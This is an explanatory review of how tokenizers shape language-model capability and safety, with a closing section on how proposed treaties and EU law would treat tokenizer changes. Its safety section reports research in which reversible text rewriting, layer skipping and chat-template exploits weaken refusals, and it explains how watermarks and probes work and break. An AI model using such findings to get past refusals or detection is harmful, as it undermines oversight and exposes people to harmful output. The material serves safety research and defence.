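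Tokenizers still affect capability, even if nobody can predict the effect. Some pairs of Schmidt and colleagues' models have the same layers, the same matrix shapes and the same vocabulary, which was built with the Unigram algorithm. They differ only in the rule for cutting text into tokens. With 32,768 vocabulary entries, the model whose tokenizer picks the most probable sequence of tokens averaged 46.3%, and the one whose tokenizer picks the shortest sequence averaged 42.0%. The gap was about as large at two other vocabulary sizes.

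### A natural experiment at the edge of the vocabulary

BPE adds entries to the vocabulary one at a time, and the developer stops it at a round number, such as 32,000. The last entries added are hardly more common than the first ones left out. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares strings on either side of this cutoff to measure the effect of including a string in the vocabulary. Comparing all strings in the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading, because the ones in the vocabulary are much more common.

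They ran BPE past the vocabulary cutoff to rank the candidates it would have added next. They then trained a model with the normal vocabulary and measured the probability it gave to strings near the cutoff. This probability fell abruptly at the cutoff, whereas it would have changed smoothly with rank if being in the vocabulary made no difference.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average natural log probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the tokenizer's vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside it. This difference of 2.88 makes a string about 17 times as probable when it has its own token. A model that had learned the language perfectly would show no difference, since the probabilities of the pieces would multiply to the probability of the whole. In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7, and did not shrink during training.

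The factor of 17 applies to rare strings, and equals a difference of 2.88 nats, or 4.2 bits, each time one occurs. If a string occurs once in a million bytes, adding it to the vocabulary lowers the average error by only 0.000004 bits per byte. This fits with the *TokSuite* models, which all ended training with similar errors per byte. The effect matters more for a language in which a tokenizer breaks nearly every word into pieces. The experiments covered only English, so the size of the effect in such languages is unknown.

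### A larger vocabulary for input only

Developers can also scale up the vocabulary, just as they scale up the number of layers. Enlarging the embedding table takes far less computation than enlarging the output layer, so Huang, Zhu and colleagues enlarged the two separately in *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025).

The first experiments used an artificial language of three letters, with a vocabulary entry for each of the 27 possible three-letter sequences. Using these entries for input helped models of every size. Using them for output helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one with 2.4 million, perhaps because predicting three letters at once is too hard for a small model.

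For real text, they kept an ordinary tokenizer and added input rows for pairs and triples of tokens. There are far too many possible pairs to give each its own row, so different pairs share rows. In a vocabulary of ten tokens, if the current token is 3 and the previous one is 7, the pair gets the number 3 + 7 × 10 = 73. If the table has 50 rows, the pair uses row 23, the remainder when 73 is divided by 50. The program adds this row and the one for the triple to the token's own embedding.

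Huang and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters and an input vocabulary of 12.8 million entries instead of about 100,000. It matched the training error of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters. Computation in the backbone is roughly proportional to its size, so the smaller model needs about 60% less of it, and the larger embedding table slowed training by less than 5%. Each time they multiplied the number of input entries by a fixed factor, the error fell by about the same amount.

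Saving computation this way takes more memory. At 1,000 numbers per row, 12.8 million rows would hold 12.8 billion parameters, over thirty times as many as the 400-million-parameter backbone. Whether this counts as a change of tokenizer is also debatable, because the text still splits into the same tokens and the extra rows work much like the tables in Engram and the Byte Latent Transformer.

### SuperBPE and the best token length

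SuperBPE, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes tokens longer by allowing merges across spaces. "New York" can therefore be one token, which is impossible in ordinary BPE. SuperBPE's average English token covers 6.16 bytes, compared with 4.57 for Llama 3's tokenizer, so the backbone takes 26% fewer steps on the same text.

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, tested whether this helps in training. They trained 320 subword models at eight levels of compute and recorded the lowest error each tokenizer reached at each level. They also switched off 90% of the entries in Llama 3's vocabulary to get shorter tokens without changing the matrices. The last column, interpolated from their figures, gives the compute ordinary BPE would need to reach the error in the previous column.

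| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Bits per byte at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | BPE's compute for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 1.268 | 0.903 | about 0.3 × 10²¹ |
| BPE, 90% switched off | 3.71 | 1.082 | 0.847 | about 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| BPE | 4.57 | 1.064 | 0.848 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 1.068 | 0.858 | about 1.3 × 10²¹ |

At the highest level, SuperBPE needed about 1.5 times as much training compute as BPE to reach the same error, and single-character tokens needed about six times as much. Switching off most of the vocabulary hurt small models, but by the end it did very slightly better than ordinary BPE. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter tokens help because the model does more computation on each piece of text.

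However, prediction error may not be the right measure for SuperBPE. Liu and colleagues found that longer tokens improved scores on practical tasks even where error per byte got worse. SuperBPE also takes less compute to run, so a developer with many users might accept the extra compute needed for training.

Limisiewicz and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 988 versions of the Byte Latent Transformer, whose patch length is adjustable. The best average patch length in English was 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. It was longer in languages that need more bytes to express the same content, such as Russian (5.67) and Hindi (8.09). When the researchers inserted a meaningless byte after every byte of English, the best length nearly doubled, from 3.71 to 6.97. A good unit therefore seems to hold a certain amount of information rather than a certain number of bytes. Popular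 tokenizers make units that are too long for English and too short for Hindi and Vietnamese.

These results are compatible with the gains from huge input vocabularies. Huang and colleagues gave the model more information at each step but kept the number of steps the same, while SuperBPE reduces the number of steps.

### Digit grouping

Some abilities, including arithmetic, depend on the tokenizer in a more specific way. According to *TokSuite*, the tokenizers of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 split every number into single digits. Those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 first split each number into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, whereas the comma in 10,032 groups digits from the right. The table applies each rule to the sum 1337 + 8695 = 10032.

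| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1·3·3·7 | 8·6·9·5 | 1·0·0·3·2 |
| Threes from the left | 133·7 | 869·5 | 100·32 |
| Threes from the right | 1·337 | 8·695 | 10·032 |

Grouping digits from the right lets the model add token by token. In 1337 + 8695 = 10032, the last tokens give 337 + 695 = 1,032, so the model writes "032" and carries 1, and the first tokens give 1 + 8 + 1 = 10. Grouping from the left misaligns the tokens. The last tokens of the two numbers, "7" and "5", hold only units, but the last token of the answer, "32", holds tens and units. The first tokens give 133 + 869 = 1,002, and the carry from 7 + 5 makes it 1,003, so the model has to write "100" and move the 3 into the next token. This difficulty arises only when the answer has more digits than the two numbers.

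When a model adds numbers, single-digit tokens always line up by place value, and the model has only 100 pairs to learn, compared with a million pairs of three-digit groups. But long numbers take up to three times as many tokens as three-digit groups would. With any grouping, addition is also difficult because the model writes the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left.

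Comparing models with different tokenizers can't isolate the effect of digit grouping, because the tokenizers differ in many other ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead changed the grouping for a trained model. Grouping digits from the right improved its arithmetic on large numbers by 33%, without any change to its weights.

Current models show little of this on everyday problems. For example, Qwen3.8-27B solves over 96% of a standard set of school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Those problems mostly involve small numbers, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles long sums.

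### Letters inside tokens

A tokenizer also hides spelling. If "strawberry" is one token, the model receives an integer that doesn't encode the word's letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned the spelling from other evidence, such as texts that spell words out or typos that break the word into smaller tokens.

Current models have largely learned to work around the tokenizer on character-level tasks. On English spelling, the byte-level conversion of Qwen3.8-27B beat the original by about nine points when both answered directly, but by only two when they could reason first. Further training with its old tokenizer also raised Olmo 3's score on character tests by 15 points.

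Spelling also seems to be fairly separate from other abilities. Lopardo and colleagues compared the fourteen matched models' results on seven groups of character-level tasks with their general performance. Only one group, a set of 40 questions in Farsi, correlated significantly. A model's failure to count letters is therefore weak evidence about its other abilities.

### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

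Zheng and colleagues tested whether a trained model relies heavily on seeing the exact tokens it learned from, as these effects might suggest. They left the text unchanged but split it into different tokens. For instance, they could feed a model "he" and "llo" instead of "hello", although its tokenizer would never split the word that way.

Instruction-trained models still performed well, and stronger models tended to be more robust. Across 20 benchmarks, the best model kept 93.4% of its original performance when text was split at random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Splitting text into characters improved performance on some string-manipulation and code-understanding tasks by up to 14%.

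The ability to recover appears to come from instruction training. Base models also recognized the words, but they treated the unusual token splits as spelling mistakes and imitated them until their output became nonsense.

This result is compatible with the conversion of Qwen3.8-27B, which predicted text very badly in single bytes before its retraining, because the two tests differed. Zheng and colleagues' models only had to read unusual tokens and could answer in normal ones, whereas the converted model also had to predict single bytes, which it had almost never done for English. Much of a trained model's dependence on its tokenizer may therefore lie in writing rather than reading.

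### Larger models and longer training

When matched models use different tokenizers, their scores on most ordinary tests of language and reasoning differ by a few points. Scores for spelling, arithmetic with long numbers and tolerance of altered text can differ by ten points or more, and a model can lose an ability altogether if the tokenizer discards the characters needed for it. It is less clear how these differences change in larger models.

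*TokSuite* concludes that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or training does. As evidence, it reports that models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer had average accuracy drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 on altered text. But the team's tests of released models suggest otherwise. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained for far longer, had a drop of 0.11, while the team's own model with the same tokenizer had a drop of 0.26, although it was about as accurate on the unaltered questions. This difference of 0.15 is larger than the range across all fourteen tokenizers. Since increasing size alone helped little, Alibaba's longer training or better data probably explains most of the difference.

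No matched comparison comes close to the scale of the strongest current models. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, as did training the subword model it was compared with. Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

Extrapolation can't fill that gap yet. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe the best number of bytes per unit as *T*₀ / *C*^δ, where *C* is training compute. Their fit for the Byte Latent Transformer (*T*₀ = 18.2, δ = 0.035) gives about 2.4 bytes at 10²⁵ FLOP, and their fit for subword models (*T*₀ = 1,577, δ = 0.129) gives about 0.9. A token can't be shorter than one byte, so the subword formula must fail before that scale.

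## How much safety-relevant behaviour depends on the tokenizer?

A model can keep its scores on knowledge tests after a tokenizer change and still become less safe. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and avoid stereotypes mainly in a late phase of training. Ordinary benchmarks barely test these behaviours. The closest behaviour they test is instruction following, and scores for that fell after several tokenizer replacements and, for direct answers, after the conversion of Qwen3.8-27B to bytes.

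The tokenizer could matter for safety in three ways. A model may link some behaviour to individual tokens. It may have learned to refuse only when text is in a familiar form. And developers may have built their filters and monitors around one vocabulary.

### Glitch tokens

Some vocabulary entries, known as glitch tokens, make a model misread its input. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the single token "fortawesome". Given this token, a model described a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", the tokenizer split the input into ordinary tokens, and the model correctly described an icon library.

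*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to a shortage of training examples, which leaves the tokens' embeddings unstable. This shortage can occur when a string is common in the tokenizer's training data but rare in the model's.

In 2024, Land and Bartolo looked for glitch tokens by asking models to repeat them. Later researchers added tests of spelling and of counting characters. Tang and colleagues ran all three tests on every vocabulary entry and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any one. They classed 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's entries and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's as glitch tokens. Failing any one test is a broad standard, since a model may understand a word and still miscount its letters. Earlier work also linked glitch tokens to unsafe output, which these percentages don't measure.

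The obvious repair is to delete the merge that produces each glitch token, so that the model receives its pieces instead. Tang and colleagues found that this made matters worse. In Llama 3.1 8B it fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, which are far more numerous:

17.2% × (1 − 0.368) + 82.8% × 0.097 = 18.9%

As in careless pruning, the deletions broke longer tokens. "Infrastructure", for instance, is built from the glitch token "rastructure".

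One method for fixing glitch tokens leaves the tokenizer unchanged. After the tokenizer has run, a small program replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, chosen by testing the alternatives on the model. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and broke no normal ones. The text and the weights did not change, so the fault lay in how the model handled those particular tokens.

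Replacing a tokenizer removes the old glitch tokens but can add new ones, because every new entry starts untrained. Rare entries are the most likely to stay untrained, including the useless ones that ordinary vocabulary expansion often adds. A flat byte model should largely avoid this problem, since it has only 256 entries and most of them are common. Borrowing another model's vocabulary adds a further risk. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that a sabotaged donor vocabulary can make the receiving model produce unwanted output.

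### Refusals at the start of the assistant's turn

Before a chatbot replies, the software inserts a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. In Llama 3.1, this header is the ordinary word "assistant" between special tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that refusals depend heavily on this header.

Models often fail to refuse once a harmful reply is under way. Inserting the header again in the middle of such a reply usually made the model break off and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful reply. With the extra header, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

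To find out why, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. They took 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, cut each reply off at 500 tokens and sampled a vector every 25 tokens, for 600,000 examples. A probe that read the vector at an inserted header distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Probes that read the latest ordinary token were clearly less accurate in every model family tested. Inserting a line break instead of the header gave a much weaker signal.

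The link between refusals and the header presumably comes from training, in which refusals nearly always follow these tokens. Developers can also create such a link on purpose. *A2D* (2025) trained diffusion language models, which fill in text in any order, to signal a refusal with the end-of-text token. Using a reserved symbol, "the" or "claim" instead gave similar protection but reduced general ability. Several tokens can therefore serve as the signal, but a model learns to use a specific one.

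Renumbering the special tokens is harmless if their rows move with them. The danger lies in giving a turn marker a fresh row, or in letting further training alter the old one. The second can happen even if the marker never appears in the training text. For each prediction, training changes the output row of entry *i* in proportion to

(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) · *h*

where *h* is the backbone's final vector, *p*ᵢ is the entry's probability, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the entry came next and 0 if it didn't. For an absent marker, *y*ᵢ is always 0, so each step makes the marker slightly less likely.

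Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, measured how much chat models depend on their special tokens, such as turn markers. They added 10,000 vocabulary entries to chat models for each of seven languages, including Amharic and Tamil, and trained the models on plain text without turn markers. They then blended the backbone's weights with the original ones and copied the special tokens' original rows back into the input and output embedding matrices. Without the copying, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on English school mathematics fell from 58% to 37%, and its IFEval score from 47% to 39%. A few dozen rows out of more than 100,000 therefore strongly affected how the model behaved in conversation, though these tests don't include refusals.

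The byte version of Qwen3.8-27B kept all the special tokens, but this may not preserve the whole header. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues often got the clearest signal from the word "assistant", which is ordinary text in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 templates. If Qwen3.8-27B uses the same format, its byte version receives this word as nine separate bytes.

The conversation format also affects how well safety training survives later fine-tuning. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with five different templates. The model became less safe with all five, but its safety generally fell less with templates that used its chat markers. *ChatBug* (2024) reports that users who know a model's template can exploit it to get past safeguards.

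### Refusals on rewritten text

A tokenizer change alters how all text reaches the backbone, so it matters whether refusals depend on a request's meaning or its form. Li, Sovrano and colleagues tested this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) by rewriting text with simple, reversible rules that kept its meaning. They taught models to work with the rewritten text, then compared how the models handled ordinary tasks and harmful requests in the original and rewritten forms.

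The clearest experiment trained Llama 3 8B on only harmless examples. Afterwards the model did about as well on exam and mathematics questions in rewritten text as in plain text. It still refused harmful requests in plain text, but it complied with 40.3% of those in rewritten text. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with examples of refusals in either plain or rewritten text.

| Refusal examples in the training | Harmful compliance, plain text | Harmful compliance, rewritten text |
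|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| In plain text | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| In rewritten text | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error, so training on refusal examples in plain text did not noticeably help. Training on the same examples in rewritten text removed most of the failures without lowering scores on ordinary tasks.

Some of the paper's most striking results come from GPT-4.1 mini, but they are harder to interpret because a tenth of the model's training examples were harmful. After adaptation, it complied with 13.3% of harmful requests in plain text and 74.3% in rewritten text, and it chose stereotyped answers 28.7% of the time instead of 7.3%. Li and colleagues also tested commercial models by putting only harmless examples in the prompt. Harmful compliance rose from 1% to 11% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet.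 Two later Claude models returned no answer to prompts in this format, which Li and colleagues attribute to new filtering by the provider.

The model seems to fail because it recognizes harm less clearly in the unfamiliar form. Li and colleagues trained a probe on plain text to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored it by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. In layers 16 to 20, it scored about 99% on plain text and 80% on rewritten text. In the first eight layers, it scored near 50% on rewritten text. They then gave the model a rewritten request but replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the plain version of the same request. Compliance fell from 52% to 2%, so the weaker internal signal was at least partly responsible. Having the model write the request out in plain text before answering also cut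 compliance, from 40.3% to 14.3%.

### From rewritten text to a new tokenizer

All these experiments changed the characters but kept each model's original tokenizer. Replacing the tokenizer changes how the same characters are split into tokens. Either way, the backbone receives a familiar meaning in an unfamiliar form, so replacing the tokenizer could weaken refusals in the same way.

Replacing the tokenizer is probably a milder change, however. Developers usually build the new embeddings from old ones, and the early layers should compensate for much of the difference in how words are split. Instruction-trained models also coped well with unusual tokens in Zheng and colleagues' tests, though those tests provide little evidence about refusals.

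The refusal-training results still suggest that it makes sense to include examples of refusals in the retraining data after a tokenizer replacement. All of that data passes through the new tokenizer, so including refusals is like training on refusals in rewritten text, which worked. A developer who retrains only on web pages or encyclopedia articles relies on refusals learned with the old tokenizer, which is closer to the plain-text training that failed. Refusal examples also add little to the billions of tokens that developers use for retraining.

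### Changing the compute per token

A new tokenizer or a different patch length also changes how much computation the model spends on a piece of text. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that another way of saving computation, skipping some layers for some tokens, can weaken refusals in Llama 3 8B. On a small set of harmful requests designed to get past safeguards, the original model gave unsafe answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for FlexiDepth, which skips whole layers, and 31.3% for DiffSkip, which skips the feed-forward part. These rates match 8, 40 and 30 unsafe answers out of 96.

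This was hard to detect from general ability scores. FlexiDepth scored 65.5% on MMLU, close to the original model's 67.0%. DiffSkip's result is less clear, because 92% of its answers got stuck in repetition.

When Li and Harris restored one skipped layer at a time, some layers reduced the number of unsafe answers and others increased it. Restoring computation while the model read the request helped more consistently than restoring it while the model wrote. They then trained a version to choose its layers with safety in mind. It used 24% less computation per answer than FlexiDepth and gave unsafe answers 30.2% of the time, less often than FlexiDepth but far more often than the original model.

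The layer-skipping results are only indirect evidence about tokenizers. In an ordinary subword or byte model, each token or patch passes through every layer, and changing the tokenizer alters only the number of steps. The closest parallel to layer skipping is the Byte Latent Transformer, which has an adjustable patch length. The results are a reason to test refusals again at each new setting, even if scores on ordinary tasks do not drop.

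### Filters and lists of tokens

Many safety tools run outside the model. A filter that reads finished text with its own classifier has its own tokenizer, so it needs no change when the main model gets a new one. Tools that work with the main model's tokens are more likely to break when the tokenizer changes.

*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) describes a safety method for two diffusion language models that raises the chance of a refusal early in the reply. It uses a list of refusal tokens and a threshold for their combined probability, both set separately for each model. The models' top-ten lists share only four exact entries, and their thresholds are 0.00589 and 0.00221. The models differ in more than their tokenizers, but neither list would work unchanged with a new vocabulary, because the same token IDs would stand for different strings.

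Tools that protect a model during fine-tuning can also depend on the tokenizer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) presents a method that constrains a small set of "safety tokens" while a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B. With this method, the model's rates of harmful output on three tests were 1.0% to 2.6%, compared with 15.7% to 84.5% when the developer only added safe examples to the data. Replacing the tokenizer would mean identifying the safety tokens again.

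*Snare* (2026) describes a defence that relies on a token that is rare in normal writing, the word "String" without a space before it. This choice of token did not carry over to Vicuna-13B because that model has a different tokenizer.

Measures based on strings are easier to carry over to byte models. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used the probabilities of 22 typical openings to estimate how likely a model was to refuse. Researchers can calculate the same figures for a byte model by multiplying the probabilities of each opening's bytes. But the paper also examined which token each layer would predict, and found words like "sorry" in the later layers of models that refuse. The same method would show only single letters in a byte model.

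### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone check whether a particular model wrote a text. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token's integer to mark half the vocabulary as "green", then raises the scores of the green tokens. The detector splits the finished text into tokens again and counts the green ones. If *G* of *T* tokens are green, the evidence for a watermark is

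*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

With 140 green tokens out of 200, *z* is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. A detector with the wrong tokenizer would cut the text in different places and look up different integers, so it would find about 100 green tokens and *z* would be near zero.

A watermark detector can make errors even when it uses the same tokenizer as the model. The model may write "hello" as two tokens, "hel" and "lo", while the detector reads it as one. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this kind of mismatch.

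A watermark of this design needs no retraining after a tokenizer change, because it is part of the sampling software. The developer has to give the detector the new tokenizer and keep the old one for checking older texts. After a switch to bytes, the developer would also have to measure the watermark's strength again, because most bytes inside a word are nearly certain, which leaves the software little room to favour green ones. Direct tests of watermarks across a tokenizer change are hard to find.

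### Probes and feature dictionaries

Probes and feature dictionaries both read the backbone's internal vectors. Feature dictionaries break each vector into many simpler components that researchers try to interpret. Both methods depend on what the vectors mean at a given layer and position.

The evidence on whether probes transfer is mixed. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' header probes kept working after the model was fine-tuned further, so changing the weights does not necessarily break a probe. Li and colleagues' probe lost much of its accuracy when the form of the text changed, even though the tokenizer stayed the same.

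Probes fitted to later layers are more likely to still work after the tokenizer is replaced. Bolmo's first training stage matched Olmo 3's internal vectors after four layers, so a probe fitted to a later layer of Olmo 3 might also work on Bolmo, unless the second stage undid that match.

Tools that run at fixed token intervals also need new settings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest checking a reply about every 100 tokens. That is roughly 450 characters of English for a subword model but 100 for a flat byte model, so the same setting would trigger more than four times as many checks on the same text.

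The table lists what a developer would have to do after each kind of change. Most entries are inferences from how the tools work, because few researchers have tested the tools after such changes.

| Tool | Vocabulary expansion | Tokenizer replacement | Conversion to bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads finished text | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| List of banned words or refusal tokens | Add new tokens that spell the same words | Rebuild the list | Match strings of bytes instead |
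| Watermark | Update the green list and the detector | Update the green list and the detector | The same, and measure its strength again |
| Probe on turn markers | Test again | Test again, and refit if the markers or backbone changed | Test again, especially if the role name is now several bytes |
| Probe or feature dictionary on ordinary text | Test on text that contains new tokens | Refit, at least in early layers | Refit, and choose which byte or patch to read |

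### Safety scores after a vocabulary change

There is little direct evidence on safety after a vocabulary change, but Yamaguchi and colleagues provide some. They tested their models with expanded vocabularies on translated versions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which measure whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones.

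Most scores improved. The full method raised scores on all three tests for both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with gains of between 1.4 and 20 points on TruthfulQA. But expansion and further training alone lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score by 14 points. Copying back the special tokens made little difference on the two tests of hateful language, although it made more in conversation.

The gains may reflect better comprehension rather than greater safety. The original models were weak in these languages, and a model that understands a sentence better can also better judge whether it is true or hateful. The tests were in the new languages, so they can't show whether the models remained safe in English.

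Yamaguchi and colleagues also kept the old entries and retrained only the outer matrices and four layers of the backbone, which is a smaller change than fully replacing the tokenizer or converting the model to bytes. None of their three tests measures refusals. Neither do the benchmarks that researchers commonly run after those larger changes, such as MMLU, IFEval and school mathematics, so a model could pass all of them even if it no longer refused requests that it used to refuse.

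## How would rules on AI research treat a change of tokenizer?

Very few rules on AI mention tokenizers, and the most detailed text that does is a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that considers such AI, if built with present methods, likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would limit large training runs, place AI chips under inspection and restrict some research. Its rules are specific enough to apply to real tokenizer changes.

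### A definition that no rule uses

Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" with a list that includes AI architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods, data curation and training algorithms. Tokenizer methods are listed separately from architectures and data curation, but all of them count as "methods", so a ban on new methods would apply to a new tokenizer whether or not it was a change of architecture.

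But the draft contains no such ban. The defined term appears only in its own definition, and the articles that impose restrictions use other words. Under Article IV, a technical body set up by the member states keeps a whitelist of "allowed AI methods and techniques", and larger training runs may use only those. The definition in Article II suggests that the whitelist would cover tokenizers, but the draft doesn't settle how specific its items would be. A developer could fit a new vocabulary to any language if the whitelist named byte-level BPE, but would need approval to add even a few tokens if it named one particular vocabulary.

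The definition also excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Some tokenizer methods, such as regrouping digits and exact byte sampling, also leave the parameters unchanged, so the definition seems to exempt them even though it includes tokenizer methods by name.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions neither the whitelist nor tokenizers, so only readers of the full text will come across the question.

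### The compute thresholds

How closely the coalition would look at a tokenizer change depends mainly on how much training it takes. The draft sets these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit all training code and data, use only whitelisted techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
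- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Any training on a model that is older than the agreement counts as post-training, which is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. In the conversion of Qwen3.8-27B to bytes, both stages trained all 24.4 billion weights of the language part, and the model read 7.08 billion bytes, each of them one token:

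6 × (24.4 × 10⁹) × (7.08 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹

This agrees with the rough figure that Zhang and colleagues give themselves.

Bolmo 7B takes two calculations, because its first stage froze the backbone and trained only the new parts. Minixhofer and colleagues put the compute per token in that stage at about two thirds of the normal amount:

first stage: ⅔ × 6 × (7.63 × 10⁹) × (9.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.3 × 10²¹
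second stage: 6 × (7.63 × 10⁹) × (39.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹

The total of 2.1 × 10²¹ is a little low, because the formula counts only tokens and Bolmo's encoder and decoder process every byte. But even if every weight had processed all 216 billion bytes, the total would have been 9.9 × 10²¹, still just under the threshold.

The table also applies the formula to other models. The figure for Qwen3.8-27B assumes ten trillion tokens of training text, which is cautious because Zhang and colleagues refer to "tens of trillions".

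| Training | Approximate FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 800 million tokens after a tokenizer swap | 3 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed |
| Qwen3.8-27B, conversion to bytes | 1 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Bolmo 7B, conversion from Olmo 3 | 2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Tucano 2 (3.7 billion parameters), up to 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Byte Latent Transformer (8 billion parameters), from scratch | 5 × 10²² | Inspection and whitelisted techniques |
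| Qwen3.8-27B, original training | at least 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |

The draft would therefore prohibit training another Qwen3.8-27B from scratch but allow a developer to give the existing model an entirely different vocabulary. The whitelist is the only part of the draft that would check techniques individually, and it would not apply to any of the conversions above.

Inspectors might not be present when a tokenizer is changed. The draft requires monitored facilities for any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100s. Zhang and colleagues stayed under both limits with eight H200s, which have the computing power of eight H100s and about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, compared with a limit of 1,280.

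Converting a larger model with the same 7.08 billion bytes of text would take more compute, reaching the 10²² FLOP threshold at about 235 billion parameters, counting only those active at each step. Scher and colleagues also don't specify whether successive training runs on one model count together. If each run counts separately, a developer could split a long conversion into several runs, each below the threshold.

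A compute limit also makes some tokenizers less attractive, even if it doesn't mention them. Under the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a subword model the size of Qwen3.8-27B could train on about 6.2 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion bytes of English. A flat byte version could train on only 6.8 trillion bytes, because its backbone runs once for every byte.

### Two versions of the research ban

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research regardless of the compute it takes, so small experiments still fall under it. The article covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase" a general-purpose model's capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop such a system. The technical body would then either monitor the research or prohibit it.

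The byte conversion of Qwen3.8-27B would pass this test easily, because it improved the model's spelling but made it slower and lost some of its knowledge. Most other tokenizer changes would probably pass too. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and that the Transformer architecture alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. Huang and colleagues' very large input vocabulary cut backbone computation by about 60%, a factor of 2.5, which is about ten months of progress at the usual rate. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a saving of this size is dramatic, but they would not have to decide whether the extra rows belong to the tokenizer or the architecture.

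Another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. This draft has the same definition, including "tokenizer methods", and the same compute limits. But its article on training contains no whitelist, and a developer may go ahead with a mid-sized run if the supervising agency doesn't respond within 30 days.

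The book's version makes up for this with a much broader research ban. In Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, restricted research includes any improvement to the methods defined in Article II that would improve a model's capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", without qualifiers such as "significantly" or "dramatically". A tokenizer that splits Odia into fewer tokens makes a model more efficient to use, so research on it would be restricted. Research on the byte conversion would be restricted too, because better spelling is a capability. The agency could still classify either project as "controlled" and only monitor it.

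The two texts thus treat the same work very differently, although they define tokenizer methods in the same words. The MIRI draft also explicitly permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. A tokenizer for one language might qualify, but a better tokenizer for all languages probably wouldn't.

### European law and the definition of open source

The rules that already apply in Europe require documentation rather than permission. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document its architecture and number of parameters and, as a separate item, the modality and format of its inputs and outputs. The annex doesn't mention tokenizers. Replacing a tokenizer would usually change the parameter count, and adding image codes would usually add a modality, but a new text vocabulary of the same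 size would change neither entry. The provider would have to report that change under another heading, the main design choices.

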